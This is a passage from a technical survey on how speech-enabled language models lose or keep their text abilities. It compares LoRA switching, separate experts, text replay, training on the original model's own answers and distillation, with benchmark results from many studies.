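If both models ran the same computation on the same prompts, their results could differ only through randomness in generating or grading the replies. Randomness could explain some of these differences, but the multimodal model did worse in every one. The refusal rates for harmless requests equal 52 and 66 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, the test Microsoft used. Other possible causes are a different checkpoint of the text model, a different system prompt, or a correction that stayed on by mistake.

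A developer can check the bypass more directly by running typed prompts and computing the divergence F that Cuervo and colleagues use. F should be zero up to rounding error, and a larger value would mean that a correction was still running.

With the correction on, the model scored 54.3% on a spoken English version of the knowledge test MMLU. Phi-4-Mini scored 67.3% on typed MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt. These scores suggest that the model could not use a good deal of its knowledge when the questions were spoken, although the test conditions differ too much for the 13-point difference to be an exact measure of the gap between text and speech.

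*Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious use of the same switch at IBM. The LoRA correction has rank 64 and affects only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. IBM trained the correction together with the connector on transcription and translation. The software turns the correction on when a prompt contains both an audio marker and an audio file, and otherwise runs the original Granite text model.

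To answer a spoken question, the system first transcribes the recording with the correction on, then gives the transcript to the same text model with the correction off, so the original model writes every answer. This works like a cascade in which the recogniser and the text model share most of their weights, so only one copy of the language model has to fit in memory. The larger version gets 1.5% and 3.0% of words wrong on the two halves of the audiobook test.

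Saon and colleagues acknowledge that two passes take more computation, though storing intermediate results can partly offset this. As cascades usually do, the design also loses the speaker's tone and leaves recognition errors uncorrected. Phi-4-Multimodal avoids both problems in principle, but its answers to spoken questions come from the altered model.

### Separate experts and separate final layers

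Some models give speech its own weights but don't make them removable. Several use a mixture of experts, which replaces a layer's feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *MoST* (2026), for example, divides its experts into non-overlapping text and audio groups.

This separation reduces interference, but it preserves the original text behaviour only if everything that processes text stays fixed, including the router and the attention layers. Shao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTalk*, did not keep it fixed. They started from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a text model that already has experts, and measured how heavily speech and text each used them. In each layer, they assigned the six experts with the highest value of

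audio load × (1 − text load)

to speech. Another 58 remained text experts and two served both. The team trained the speech and text experts separately at first, with the router frozen, and then trained all the experts and the router together.

The average score on twelve text tests fell from 53.06% to 50.17%, a relative loss of 5.45%. Every score fell, including the mathematics scores, although the text experts' training data included about 312,000 mathematics examples. The loss is small for a model that generates speech itself, and Shao and colleagues found a much larger loss of 44% for GLM-4-Voice. But the two models differ in backbone and training data, so the comparison can't show how much the experts contributed.

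A developer who wants a removable part might prefer to add new speech experts instead of reassigning existing ones. Shao and colleagues tested a version with six added experts. Answering in text, it averaged 31.1% on three sets of spoken questions, compared with 46.9% for the version with reassigned experts. They attribute the lower score to a change in how the router distributes tokens. The paper gives no scores on typed questions for the added-expert version, so it doesn't show whether text ability suffered less than with reassigned experts.

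*MOSS-Speech* separates speech from text only near the output. Its backbone, Qwen3-8B, has 36 layers. Speech and text share the first 32, and then each has its own four final layers. The team chose this split after finding, in an earlier model, that the hidden states for a sentence and its recording grew more alike through the lower layers and diverged again in the last few.

The separate layers alone preserved little of the model's text ability. The original model scored 76.60% on MMLU. Training every weight from the start lowered this to 60.97% without the separate layers and 62.11% with them. Another version, which scored 67.26%, began with the text weights frozen and later trained the shared layers, while the text embeddings, the four text layers and the text output layer stayed frozen. Those frozen text layers still received altered input from the shared layers below, so freezing them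 alone could not preserve the original answers.

### Conversations that mix typing and speech

Suppose a user asks aloud which river runs through Cairo, then types "How long is it?" The typed question's meaning depends on the recording, which the original text model can't process, so there is no original behaviour to restore for this conversation. The closest standard for comparison is the original model's answer when a correct transcript replaces the recording.

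A system can keep the speech parts running for the rest of the conversation. When Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe tested their models on text with the new layers running, the larger model lost 2.7 to 10.5 points, depending on the type and placement of the layers. These results approximate that case, but the test prompts contained no audio. A recording might disturb the model further, so the loss in a mixed conversation could be larger.

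Turning the speech parts off for each typed turn seems safer, but the model still needs what the user said aloud. If it reuses the stored results for the recording, the original layers must combine them with text states computed without the speech parts, which training doesn't normally prepare the model to do. If it processes the recording again with the speech parts off, it loses the weights trained to interpret the sound. Phi-4-Multimodal might do better than a model with inserted layers, because its encoder and connector were first trained with the text model frozen. But its connector was later trained with the LoRA correction on, so the outcome is still uncertain.

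Granite's two-pass design solves this problem by replacing each recording with its transcript. Every answer then comes from the original model reading text, as if the user had typed it. This doesn't guarantee that the transcript is accurate or that it conveys the speaker's tone. Transcripts can also help a model that handles long audio histories poorly, as they did for Muse-Spark in the multi-turn tests described earlier.

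Mixed input is common even if the user never types, because developers often give a voice assistant written instructions about its role, the length of its answers or the topics it must avoid. A model that answers recordings directly has to process those instructions with its speech parts switched on, so a perfect score on text-only prompts doesn't show that it will follow the instructions in a spoken conversation.

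In a safety test of Granite Speech, Saon and colleagues paired harmful typed instructions with either faint noise or real speech. In speech mode, the model repeated each instruction word for word and, if there was speech, transcribed it, but never carried out the instruction. The researchers conclude that the speech interface keeps the text model's strong refusal behaviour, but repeating a request isn't the same as refusing it. More likely, a correction trained only to transcribe and translate had displaced the model's normal response to instructions. The result was harmless in this test, but a typed rule about the length of answers might fail for the same reason. This is a good reason to let the unmodified model write the answer in the second pass.

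Switching between text and speech during a conversation also takes computation. Inserted layers have their own attention, which needs stored results for all earlier turns. If the model handled those turns with the layers off, it must process them again when the user starts to speak. Placing the inserted layers in the top half of the model reduces this work, because the lower half's results for typed turns are the same with or without them. A two-pass system can keep the original model's stored results for the whole written conversation and add only the new transcript.

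## Mixing text data into speech training

When a conversation mixes typing and speech, the weights that speech training has changed must also process the text. The most common way to preserve the model's text ability is text replay, which adds text-only examples to the speech training. Replay needs no change to the architecture and leaves the weights free to learn speech. It doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its text ability, and the result depends heavily on which text the developer chooses and how much of it.

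### How replay works

Hsiao and colleagues define replay for a model that trains in several stages. D₀ stands for the original model's text data and D₁, D₂ and so on for the datasets of the speech stages. Stage i then trains on

D′ᵢ = Dᵢ ∪ Sample(D₀, s|Dᵢ|) ∪ … ∪ Sample(Dᵢ₋₁, s|Dᵢ|).

Sample(D, k) draws k random examples from D, |Dᵢ| is the number of examples in the current stage, and s is the sampling ratio. Each replayed example keeps the format of its own task, so a typed conversation still has a typed request and a written answer.

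The researchers set s to 0.005. Their third stage, spoken question answering, replays examples from the original text, transcription and synthesis datasets. If the stage has 200,000 examples of its own, replay adds 1,000 from each dataset, or 3,000 in all. That is 1.5% more data, and only a third of the added examples are typed conversation. In the first stage, replay adds 0.5%, all of it text.

Even this small amount prevented most of the collapse in factual knowledge. On typed Web Questions, replay cut the loss from 57.9 points to 6.3. On IFEval, replay raised the score from 9.2% to 47.5%, which was still 19.6 points below the score before speech training. The replayed text may contain few requests with exact rules about length or format, which would explain why instruction following recovered less, but the study doesn't test this. After the first stage, the study also replays text and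 earlier speech data together, so it can't show how much the text alone contributed.

Replaying earlier speech data protects speech skills. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a speech recogniser for 28 languages. After further training on Ukrainian alone, its word error rate on Spanish rose from 4.1% to 90.3%, and it produced Ukrainian text for other languages. With 1,000 replayed samples for each original language, the Spanish rate was 4.8%, and the model still learned Ukrainian, with an error rate of 17.6%. The experiment tested speech recognition, not typed conversation, but it is another case in which a small sample prevented a severe loss. Developers can also replay pairs of better and worse answers during preference training.

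### Why practising text limits the damage

Freezing and LoRA restrict how the weights can change but leave the speech loss as it was. Replay changes the loss itself. If a share p of the examples is text, training minimises

L(θ) = (1 − p) L_speech(θ) + p L_text(θ).

A change that improves transcription and damages typed answers now lowers the first term and raises the second.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows what the text term does when the original model wrote the replayed text. Let π be the original model's distribution over texts x, and P_θ the distribution of the model in training. The divergence between them is

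D_KL(π ‖ P_θ) = E[log π(x)] − E[log P_θ(x)],

where the averages run over texts sampled from π. The first average doesn't depend on θ. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary next-token loss on the original model's own text. Training on such text therefore penalises any departure from the original model's predictions. It reduces nearly the same quantity as F, the measure of forgetting that Cuervo and colleagues use, except that they compute F on existing text.

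A simple case shows how this penalty interacts with speech training. Suppose the weights move a distance d in one direction. The speech loss falls at a steady rate g as d grows, while the divergence on text grows as ½cd², where c measures how strongly text predictions depend on that direction. The two effects balance at

d = (1 − p) g / (p c).

With no text in the mixture, p is zero and nothing stops the weights from moving. With some text, the weights stay close to their original values in directions where c is large, but can move a long way in directions that matter little for text. Null-space LoRA is meant to identify those directions in advance, while replay leaves them to be found during training. The formula also shows why replay usually reduces forgetting without eliminating it, since d stays above zero as long as the speech loss still pulls the weights in that direction. Real losses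 aren't this simple, so a developer can't use the formula to choose the share of text.

*Forgetting in Language Models* describes a transformer with 2 million weights trained on four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing them, sorting them and adding them with wrap-around. Mixing in examples that the model itself had generated eliminated forgetting of the earlier tasks. Samples from such a small model can easily cover everything it can do, but a sample from a large text model covers only part of its behaviour, and replay does not directly protect the rest.

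### VoiceTextBlender

VoiceTextBlender, whose speech-only variants came up earlier, is the clearest test of text replay in a speech model. Peng and colleagues built it from a 2.5-billion-parameter Gemma model, a speech encoder and a connector. They trained all the weights of the encoder and connector, and fine-tuned Gemma with rank-32 LoRA. The model accepts speech, text or both, and answers in text.

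Many speech models go through several stages, with more trainable parts and harder tasks at each one. VoiceTextBlender has a single stage that draws on every kind of data from the start:

| Data | Examples | Hours of audio | Sampling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed conversations of several turns | 94,000 | none | 15.0% |
| Transcription and translation | 32.8 million | 85,000 | 75.6% |
| Typed questions about recordings | 4.1 million | 20,000 | 3.8% |
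| Requests that are partly or wholly spoken | 309,800 | 546 | 5.7% |

If the researchers drew every example equally often, typed conversations would make up less than 0.3% of the training, so the 15% ratio greatly increases their weight. But each processor's batch holds either four speech examples or one typed conversation. If the ratio applies to batches, text makes up about 4% of the examples, and the model goes through the 94,000 conversations about ten times during training.

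The team trained three other versions to test the design, all without typed conversations in the training data. In the table below, the first four scores are percentages on typed tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), complex reasoning (BBH) and knowledge (MMLU). The last is the score GPT-4 gave to answers to typed questions about real recordings.

| Version | GSM8K | IFEval | BBH | MMLU | Word errors, English | Questions about recordings |
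|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text backbone, no speech training | 24.8 | 20.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 | – | – |
| Text and speech together, LoRA | 23.6 | 22.4 | 30.0 | 34.8 | 7.90% | 0.828 |
| Speech only, LoRA | 2.4 | 12.9 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 7.83% | 0.828 |
| Speech only, frozen backbone | 24.8 | 20.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 | 9.96% | 0.028 |
| Speech only, frozen first and then LoRA | 6.8 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 25.9 | 8.92% | 0.666 |

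The second and third rows show the effect of replay, since the two versions have the same architecture and differ only in whether the training includes typed conversations. Adding these conversations raised GSM8K from 2.4% to 23.6% and barely changed speech quality. The English word error rate rose by 0.07 points, and the score on questions about recordings did not change. The largest drop among the speech tests was one point in English-to-German translation, where the model scores about 30.

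The model lost some of its text ability. Peng and colleagues call the results comparable to those of the backbone, which is fair for GSM8K, where the 1.2-point drop is 16 problems out of 1,319. It is less so for BBH, where the 3.2-point drop is about a tenth of the original score. Many BBH questions offer a few options, so guessing would score far higher than the speech-only version's 0.2%. That version had probably stopped writing answers that the scoring program could recognise, so replay may have preserved the habit of giving recognisable answers as well as the ability to reason.

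The frozen version scores only 0.028 on questions about recordings. Peng and colleagues infer that the backbone has trouble understanding speech unless it is trained too. But the frozen version transcribes English with a 10% word error rate, so the backbone does receive most of the words. Its connector was trained mostly on transcription and translation, each with one fixed instruction, and may have learned to trigger those tasks whatever the question. Freeze-Omni, whose developers trained a separate prompt for spoken questions, answers many of them with a frozen backbone. The low score therefore shows that this training mixture doesn't suit a frozen model, without showing that freezing rules out good answers.

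The success may not fully carry over to other models, for two reasons. First, the backbone is weak. It solves a quarter of the school mathematics problems and scores 35.5% on MMLU, only 10.5 points above guessing. A stronger model has more abilities to lose, including some that a small set of conversations may not exercise. Second, the team had ideal text for replay, because they had instruction-tuned the base version of Gemma themselves on the same conversations that they later replayed. They avoided Google's official chat version because its tuning data are secret.

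### Which text to replay

Most developers want to start from the best finished chat model they can get, but they can't see the data it was trained on. Lee (2024), in *Teaching Foundation Models New Skills*, identifies the lack of open training data for models such as Llama as an obstacle to replay. Developers then have to find a substitute for the original data.

Hsiao and colleagues used Magpie-Air, a public set of requests and answers generated by Llama 3 8B. An instruction-tuned model will write a plausible request if its input contains only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it can then answer that request. The backbone in their study was a different Llama model with 11 billion weights, and they assumed that text from a closely related model would resemble the backbone's undisclosed training data. The model recovered its ability to answer factual questions, which suggests that the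 text was similar enough for that purpose. But the researchers also made their spoken questions and answers from Magpie-Air, after removing topics such as mathematics and code, so the third stage trained the model on similar content in both speech and text.

Text from an unrelated source is riskier. The loss on replayed text is lowest when the model imitates the source of that text, so replay pulls the model away from its original behaviour even before speech training has changed it. For example, *DACP* (2025), which adapts text models to summarise phone calls, replayed 25 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and later added general instructions to preserve instruction following. GPT-4 wrote the answers to these instructions and human reviewers refined them. Such data can keep a model competent at following instructions while replacing its style, its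 usual answer length and its way of handling doubtful requests with GPT-4's. This may be acceptable to a developer who mainly wants a useful product, but a developer who wants to preserve behaviour that has already been tested should prefer answers from the original model.

Those answers also preserve the original model's mistakes, and a random sample will contain few examples of rare behaviour. Where the original data are public, a developer can combine them with the model's answers. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open text model, on a mixture that includes part of its original post-training data, along with conversations and worked reasoning from the unmodified model. The original examples help with instruction following, and the reasoning outputs are meant to keep the model working through a problem before answering.

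Text abilities can survive speech training unevenly when the training data favour some of them. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for speech on a mixture that included reasoning problems from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. Accuracy on typed GSM8K problems stayed at 69.5%, but accuracy on MMLU, which tests knowledge, fell by 4.2 points, and the share of individual IFEval instructions that the model followed fell by 10.9 points.

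The mixture also makes the GSM8K result hard to interpret, as the paper acknowledges. A model that practised similar problems during speech training may have relearned the skill rather than retained it. When scoring accepted only GSM8K's exact answer format, accuracy rose from 8.1% to 68.7% because the training had taught the model that format. Anyone choosing text for replay should therefore leave some abilities out of it and test those too, to see whether the model keeps skills it hasn't practised.

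### How much text is enough

The largest text share in these studies is more than a hundred times the smallest, though the two studies count different things. Hsiao and colleagues replayed typed text equal to 0.5% of the examples in each stage. They tried only that share, and Peng and colleagues tried only 15%, so neither study shows whether more or less text would have worked better.

Two studies of speech pre-training varied the share of text in the training data. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) tested text-only data at 0% to 50% of the tokens in small runs, with 150 million weights and 10 billion tokens. The loss on held-out text fell sharply between 0% and 2.5% and more slowly after that. The loss on audio was no worse with 5% text than with none, but rose at higher shares. The researchers chose 5% for their later models and suggest that developers who care more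 about knowledge and reasoning could use more text.

*Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) settled on a mixture with far more text. It compares three ratios of speech tokens to text tokens on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage:

| Model | Speech : text | Spoken HellaSwag | Typed HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech-text model | 1 : 2 | 36.8 | 47.1 |
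| Ordinary speech-text model | 1 : 1 | 37.0 | 45.4 |
| The paper's own design | 1 : 2 | 41.3 | 49.7 |
| The paper's own design | 1 : 1 | 41.2 | 47.2 |

Raising the share of speech from a third to a half barely changed the spoken score but lowered the typed score by about two points. A ratio of 1:3 lowered the spoken score of the paper's design to 40.2, so two thirds text was the best of the three mixes.

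The recommendations of 5% and 67% text conflict less than they seem to. The 5% counts only separate text documents, and the speech data in that study already come with transcripts. Its researchers also chose the largest share that didn't harm audio performance, while those in the other study looked for the best average accuracy across typed and spoken input. Both experiments measure a model's performance after pre-training on a given mixture. Neither compares the result with a finished chat model, so they offer only rough guidance on how much text such a model needs to keep its abilities.

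Developers of large speech models have used large shares of text data without showing that they needed so much. Half of Moshi's pre-training batches contained only text. On MMLU, its backbone Helium scored 54.3%, while Moshi scored 49.8% after pre-training on single-speaker audio and 49.7% after learning to hold conversations. Moshi still lost about 15% of Helium's margin over random guessing, nearly all of it before the conversational training.

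A version trained without the text batches was less accurate on spoken questions, by 3.4 points on Web Questions, 1.0 on Llama Questions and 4.5 on TriviaQA. Training on text therefore helped the model answer aloud, but because the test used spoken questions, it doesn't measure forgetting directly. It also compares only half text with no text, and a much smaller share of text might have given most of the benefit.

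*GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on a trillion tokens, with the share of text-only data fixed at 30% to maintain text performance. The paper reports no benchmarks with typed input and no runs with other shares. Most of the remaining data alternate between text and speech, so slightly more than half of all the tokens are text.

Yet later tests of the released GLM-4-Voice found severe forgetting, including the 13.6-point drop that Cuervo and colleagues measured. The second training stage may be partly responsible. Zeng and colleagues describe its data as spoken dialogues, with mathematics and code removed, and list no typed conversations. The model trained on the speech answers 20 times and on the text answers four times. If that stage caused much of the damage, mixing text into the first stage could not have prevented it. That would be a good reason to replay text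 in every stage, as Hsiao and colleagues' algorithm does. However, nobody has published GLM-4-Voice's scores on typed questions before and after the second stage.

Developers still mix large amounts of text into training in 2026. Qwen3.8-Omni's training, for example, included 1.1 trillion text tokens. Comparing finished models' benchmark scores can't show how much effect this text has. *MoST* reports that its own model scores 55.4% on MMLU and 66.9% on GSM8K, while Moshi scores 49.8% and 40.3%. But the two models started from different text models, so the gaps reflect differences in their original abilities as well as in how much of those abilities they retained.

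### Conversations that combine speech and text

A developer can also mix speech and text within one example. Peng and colleagues took typed requests from two public instruction datasets and replaced a random run of sentences in each request with synthetic speech. The spoken part can come anywhere in the request or make up all of it. The model then learns to give the same written answer whichever parts the user speaks.

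The VoiceTextBlender team used requests that mix speech and text to avoid a weakness of ordinary question-answering data, in which the question is always typed and the recording only supplies the material it asks about. When they gave SALMONN, which had trained on such data, an instruction entirely in speech, it tended to transcribe the instruction instead of carrying it out. VoiceTextBlender followed 19.1% of spoken IFEval prompts, compared with 11.3% for the 13-billion-parameter SALMONN and 14.0% for Qwen2-Audio. It scored only 3.3 points higher on typed prompts, although both scores are low. The team trained no version without the mixed requests, so the comparison doesn't show how much those requests helped.

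The speech-only version shows that mixed requests can't replace text-only training. It was trained on the same mixed requests, with varied instructions and full written answers, and still lost nearly all its ability in school mathematics. Mixed requests were a small part of its data, and a larger share might have helped more. But every one of them contained a recording, so the model was never trained to answer a request that was only typed.

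Training on text may help a model handle conversations that mix typing and speech. VoiceTextBlender's speech training examples all had a single turn, while its typed conversations had several. Peng and colleagues show the trained model holding a conversation in which the user switches between typing and speaking, and they credit the joint training. Their evidence is a few printed examples, with no score for multi-turn dialogue.

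GLM-4-Voice applied the idea on a far larger scale. Zeng and colleagues took ordinary text from pre-training corpora and used a model to convert parts of it directly into speech tokens, without generating audio first. A passage about Cairo might begin in words and continue in speech tokens, so the model being trained must use what it knows from text to predict speech, and vice versa. This should mainly narrow the text-speech gap. The team relied on separate text-only data to maintain performance on typed input.

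### What replay costs

Training on text uses computation that could have gone to speech. If the amount of speech stays the same and text makes up a share p of all tokens, the total grows by p / (1 − p). A text share of 5% adds about 5% to the training, 30% adds 43%, and 50% doubles it. *DACP* doubled its continued pre-training this way, adding 25 billion tokens of replay to 25 billion tokens about the new subject. If the developer fixes the total instead, text replaces some of the speech, which may explain why audio performance was worse at higher text shares in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*.

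Replay can add very little training time to fine-tuning. Hsiao and colleagues trained all three stages in about five days on four graphics processors. If training time grows with the number of examples, their replay added less than two hours. Generating answers with the original model takes extra computation, but a developer can store the answers and reuse them in every later stage.

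## Training on answers written by the original model

Text replay adds typed examples to offset the effect of speech data on the model's text abilities. A developer can also reduce that effect directly by changing the answers in the speech data. For example, an emotion dataset might pair a recording of a sad voice with the question "How does the speaker feel?" and the answer "sad", whereas a chat model would more likely reply in a sentence or two. Training on the label teaches the model something about the voice, but also teaches it to answer in one word. If the original model writes the answer instead, the speech model doesn't have to learn a new style.

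As with replayed text, the loss is lowest when the model imitates the source of its training answers. If that source is the original model, the backbone can reach the minimum with its original weights, provided the connector makes the recording resemble the text closely enough. Training on answers from any other source pushes the model to change how it answers, even if it recognizes the speech perfectly.

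Training on the original model's answers reduces forgetting but doesn't rule it out. Early in training, the connector gives the backbone poor vectors, so training updates every trainable backbone weight even when the original model wrote the answers. The loss also doesn't measure how the model responds to typed input.

### Describing a recording in words

The original model can't hear the recordings it has to answer questions about. In *DeSTA2*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked around this by giving it a written description:

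1. They turned each recording into a line of text with a time stamp, the spoken words and up to 11 other attributes, such as the speaker's gender, emotion, accent and speed. The attributes came from existing labels or from specialised recognition networks.
2. Llama3-8B-Instruct read this line with the question "What can you hear from the audio?" and answered freely.
3. The speech model received the recording with the same question and learned to give the same answer.

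The third step trained only the connector, which has 22.3 million weights, on 155 hours of speech. The backbone also received Whisper's transcript as text, so the connector mainly had to supply what the transcript left out. Because the backbone was frozen, training could not change its answers to typed prompts, whatever targets were used. The targets could still affect how well the model followed instructions about a recording, and the team tested this by training on different answers made from the same descriptions. The scores come from Dynamic-SUPERB, a set of 48 speech classification tasks with written instructions.

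| Training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Captions from Llama3-8B, written under a special system prompt | 7.24 |
| The written descriptions themselves | 33.13 |
| Three question-answer pairs per recording, from Llama3-70B | 50.33 |
| One question-answer pair per recording, from Llama3-70B | 50.56 |
| Llama3-8B's free answers | 56.78 |

Llama3-8B wrote the answers in both the worst and the best run. In the worst run, a system prompt specified how the captions should look, and the trained model tended to produce captions whatever the user asked. This suggests that even when the original model writes the answers, it should do so without extra instructions.

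Longer training on another model's answers may also weaken some abilities. Using three question-answer pairs instead of one tripled the number of updates. The score on tasks about noise and other degradation rose from 46.5 to 54.0, but the score on tasks about spoken content fell from 77.3 to 65.0.

### Whose answers work best

In *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the recipe to 7,000 hours of speech, music and other sounds, and used thousands of prompts instead of one. The new backbone, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote about 5 million answers. The team says another model could write such a set within a day on a single graphics processor. The trained model scored 93.9% on Speech-IFEval, about the same as its text-only reference (93.5%). On spoken VoiceBench it scored 74.5, three points below a cascade of Whisper and the same Llama model.

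In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues isolated the effect of which model writes the answers. They kept the recordings and prompts of 500,000 examples fixed and had different models write the answers. They also measured the answers' perplexity under the backbone, which is low when the backbone could easily have written them itself. In the table, the audio score is from Dynamic-SUPERB, the reasoning score is from questions that combine a sound with general knowledge, and the last column is the forgetting rate on Speech-IFEval.

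| Backbone | Answers written by | Perplexity | Audio tasks | Reasoning about sounds | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, frozen | Itself | 1.61 | 66.1 | 61.3 | −2.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B, frozen | Llama3.1-70B | 2.20 | 69.4 | 67.4 | −4.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B, frozen | Gemma3-12B | 4.85 | 58.2 | 32.3 | −2.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B, frozen | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.54 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
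| Llama3.1-8B with LoRA | Itself | 1.61 | 66.5 | 64.9 | −2.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B with LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.54 | 69.4 | 52.9 | −10.1% |

The two LoRA runs are the most informative about forgetting, because only in those runs could training change the backbone's behaviour. The model lost four times as much of its ability to follow instructions when trained on Qwen's answers as when trained on its own. It also did better on the audio tasks with Qwen's answers, so a developer who looked only at those tasks would have chosen the more damaging data. Lu and colleagues infer that the LoRA correction mostly encoded the difference in style between the two models. That would help explain why weakening SALMONN's correction restored much of its instruction following. The evidence is indirect, because each test item included a recording and the team reports no text-only scores for these runs.

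The paper's table only partly supports its further claim that training on a model's own answers consistently works better than training on those of other models, including stronger ones. Answers from Llama3.1-70B gave better results on audio tasks and on reasoning about sounds, but slightly worse instruction following. A larger model from the same family may be close enough in style for its better answers to outweigh the mismatch.

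Perplexity is only a rough guide to which answers are safe to train on. Gemma's answers had the highest perplexity, yet training on them stayed stable, while the model trained on Qwen's answers began to repeat itself after the fourth pass through the data. When the backbone answered one fixed prompt for every recording instead of varied prompts, its reasoning score was 49.9 rather than 61.3.

*AzeroS* (2026) also trains on self-generated answers with a frozen backbone and no instruction-tuning data.

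### Learning from the original model's probabilities

A written answer records a single choice at each step, but the original model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to match these probabilities as computed by a teacher. Wang and colleagues used distillation to repair a finished speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher. For each question they minimised

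L = L_CE + λτ² L_KL, with λ = 0.5 and τ = 2.

L_CE is the ordinary next-token loss on a written answer, which comes either from the dataset or from the teacher. L_KL is the divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities. Dividing both models' raw scores by the temperature τ before computing these probabilities flattens the distributions and gives unlikely alternatives more influence. The factor τ² compensates for the resulting smaller gradients.

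The training has two channels. In the text channel, the student and teacher both receive the typed question, which should reduce forgetting. In the speech channel, the student receives the question as synthetic speech while the teacher gets the text, which should narrow the text-speech gap. The questions came from Open-Orca, a public instruction dataset with answers written by GPT models. The text channel used 22,456 examples and the speech channel used 44,753.

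| Training | VoiceBench, spoken | Instruction following, spoken |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-Omni as released) | 75.08 | 53.33 |
| Speech channel, dataset answers | 71.25 | 47.39 |
| Speech channel, dataset answers and L_KL | 74.40 | 53.47 |
| Speech channel, teacher's answers | 75.66 | 53.56 |
| Speech channel, teacher's answers and L_KL | 75.76 | 55.61 |
| Both channels, teacher's answers | 77.19 | 58.40 |

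Replacing the dataset's answers with the teacher's raised the score by 4.4 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the dataset's answers failed because the model needs a large and diverse dataset to learn from, but a shortage of questions can't be the whole explanation, since the teacher answered questions from the same dataset. The probabilities helped a lot with the dataset's answers but added only 0.1 points overall with the teacher's, probably because the teacher's text already carries much of the same information. The best run didn't use L_KL, so its success comes from the answers and the second channel.

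On typed questions, the speech channel alone raised the VoiceBench average from 78.60 to 78.95 but lowered instruction following from 59.7 to 57.5. Adding the text channel raised the two scores to 79.86 and 61.6. The original text model scores 82.81 and 71.2, so distillation recovered about 30% of the overall loss and less than a fifth of the loss in instruction following. The text channel also increased the number of examples by half, so some of its benefit may come from more training. The paper gives no typed scores for the run trained on dataset answers, so that run's poor spoken result could reflect forgetting, worse understanding of speech, or both.

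### Distillation during the main speech training

Cuervo and colleagues used distillation from the start, on base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Besides F, their measure of forgetting, they define a measure of misalignment,

M = Σ D_KL( P(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁, …, wᵢ) ‖ P(wᵢ₊₁ | c₁, …, cᵢ) ),

where w is a passage of text and c is the same passage with some stretches replaced by speech. Both distributions come from the speech model P. M is zero when the model predicts the same next word whether it has read the passage or heard parts of it. In their experiments M predicted about three quarters of the variation in spoken accuracy.

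Their training objective mixes distillation with the ordinary loss:

L = α L_DIST + (1 − α) L_NLL,
L_DIST = Σ D_KL( Q(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁, …, wᵢ) ‖ P(wᵢ₊₁ | c₁, …, cᵢ) ).

L_NLL is the usual loss on the actual next words, and Q is the frozen original model. L_DIST compares the original model's predictions from text with the speech model's predictions from speech, so both forgetting and misalignment can raise it.

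The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with five values of α on 2 to 12 billion tokens. With the ordinary loss alone (α = 0), more training on public speech recordings made misalignment worse. With any amount of distillation, misalignment fell towards a floor, which they estimate at 0.32 for α = 0.25 and 0.13 for α = 1. Pure distillation on synthetic speech made from varied web text lowered the estimated floor to 0.04. Wider subject matter therefore helped greatly with distillation, although it had not reduced forgetting under the ordinary loss.

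Synthesising a whole web corpus is expensive, so the team looked for the passages that would help most. They sorted the text into 128 clusters by meaning, synthesised a small sample from each, and measured its misalignment M(c). They then drew new passages from cluster c with probability proportional to

P_web(c) · M(c)^γ, with γ = 5,

where P_web(c) is the cluster's share of the corpus. If two clusters are equally large and one has twice the misalignment, it supplies 32 times as many passages. Some clusters had high misalignment only because the synthesiser stumbled over web addresses and academic citations, so the team removed the 19 with the most pronunciation errors.

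The full method, SALAD, first distils on about 142,000 hours of natural speech, then adds selected synthetic speech equal to 1% of that amount. The table gives average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and input | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text model, typed | 76.4 | 81.6 |
| SALAD, typed | 76.9 | 82.2 |
| SALAD, spoken, natural speech only | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| SALAD, spoken, with selected synthetic speech | 72.0 | 75.4 |
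| Cascade with the original model, spoken | 73.8 | 79.4 |

Neither model shows any forgetting on these tests. The paper gives the 7B model's gain on typed input as 0.9 points, apparently because it used the 3B model's reference score for one test. The corrected gain is about 0.5. Choosing passages by misalignment also worked better than choosing them at random. On the science test OpenBookQA, the 3B model scored 76.7% with selected passages and 71.9% with random ones.

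Cuervo and colleagues credit the distillation objective for the preserved text ability, but a third of each batch in SALAD's training was ordinary text. In their comparison of objectives, raising α from 0 to 1 improved accuracy on typed questions only slightly. Distillation clearly helped with spoken questions, but replaying ordinary text may explain much of the preserved accuracy on typed ones. These are base models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results don't extend to instruction following.

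*Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2026) separates the two effects in a model that also speaks. The model hears the start of a recording and continues it one word at a time, writing each word before saying it. At each written word, a frozen copy of the original text model, which sees the true transcript, supplies the target probabilities. Replay alone improved the completion of factual statements. Distillation improved it further on both spoken and typed prompts, even though the distillation loss applied only when the model had heard speech. But the larger version still produced the right fact in at least one of five spoken attempts for only 37.9% of prompts, compared with 86.6% for its original model when typing.

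### When the original model's answers do harm

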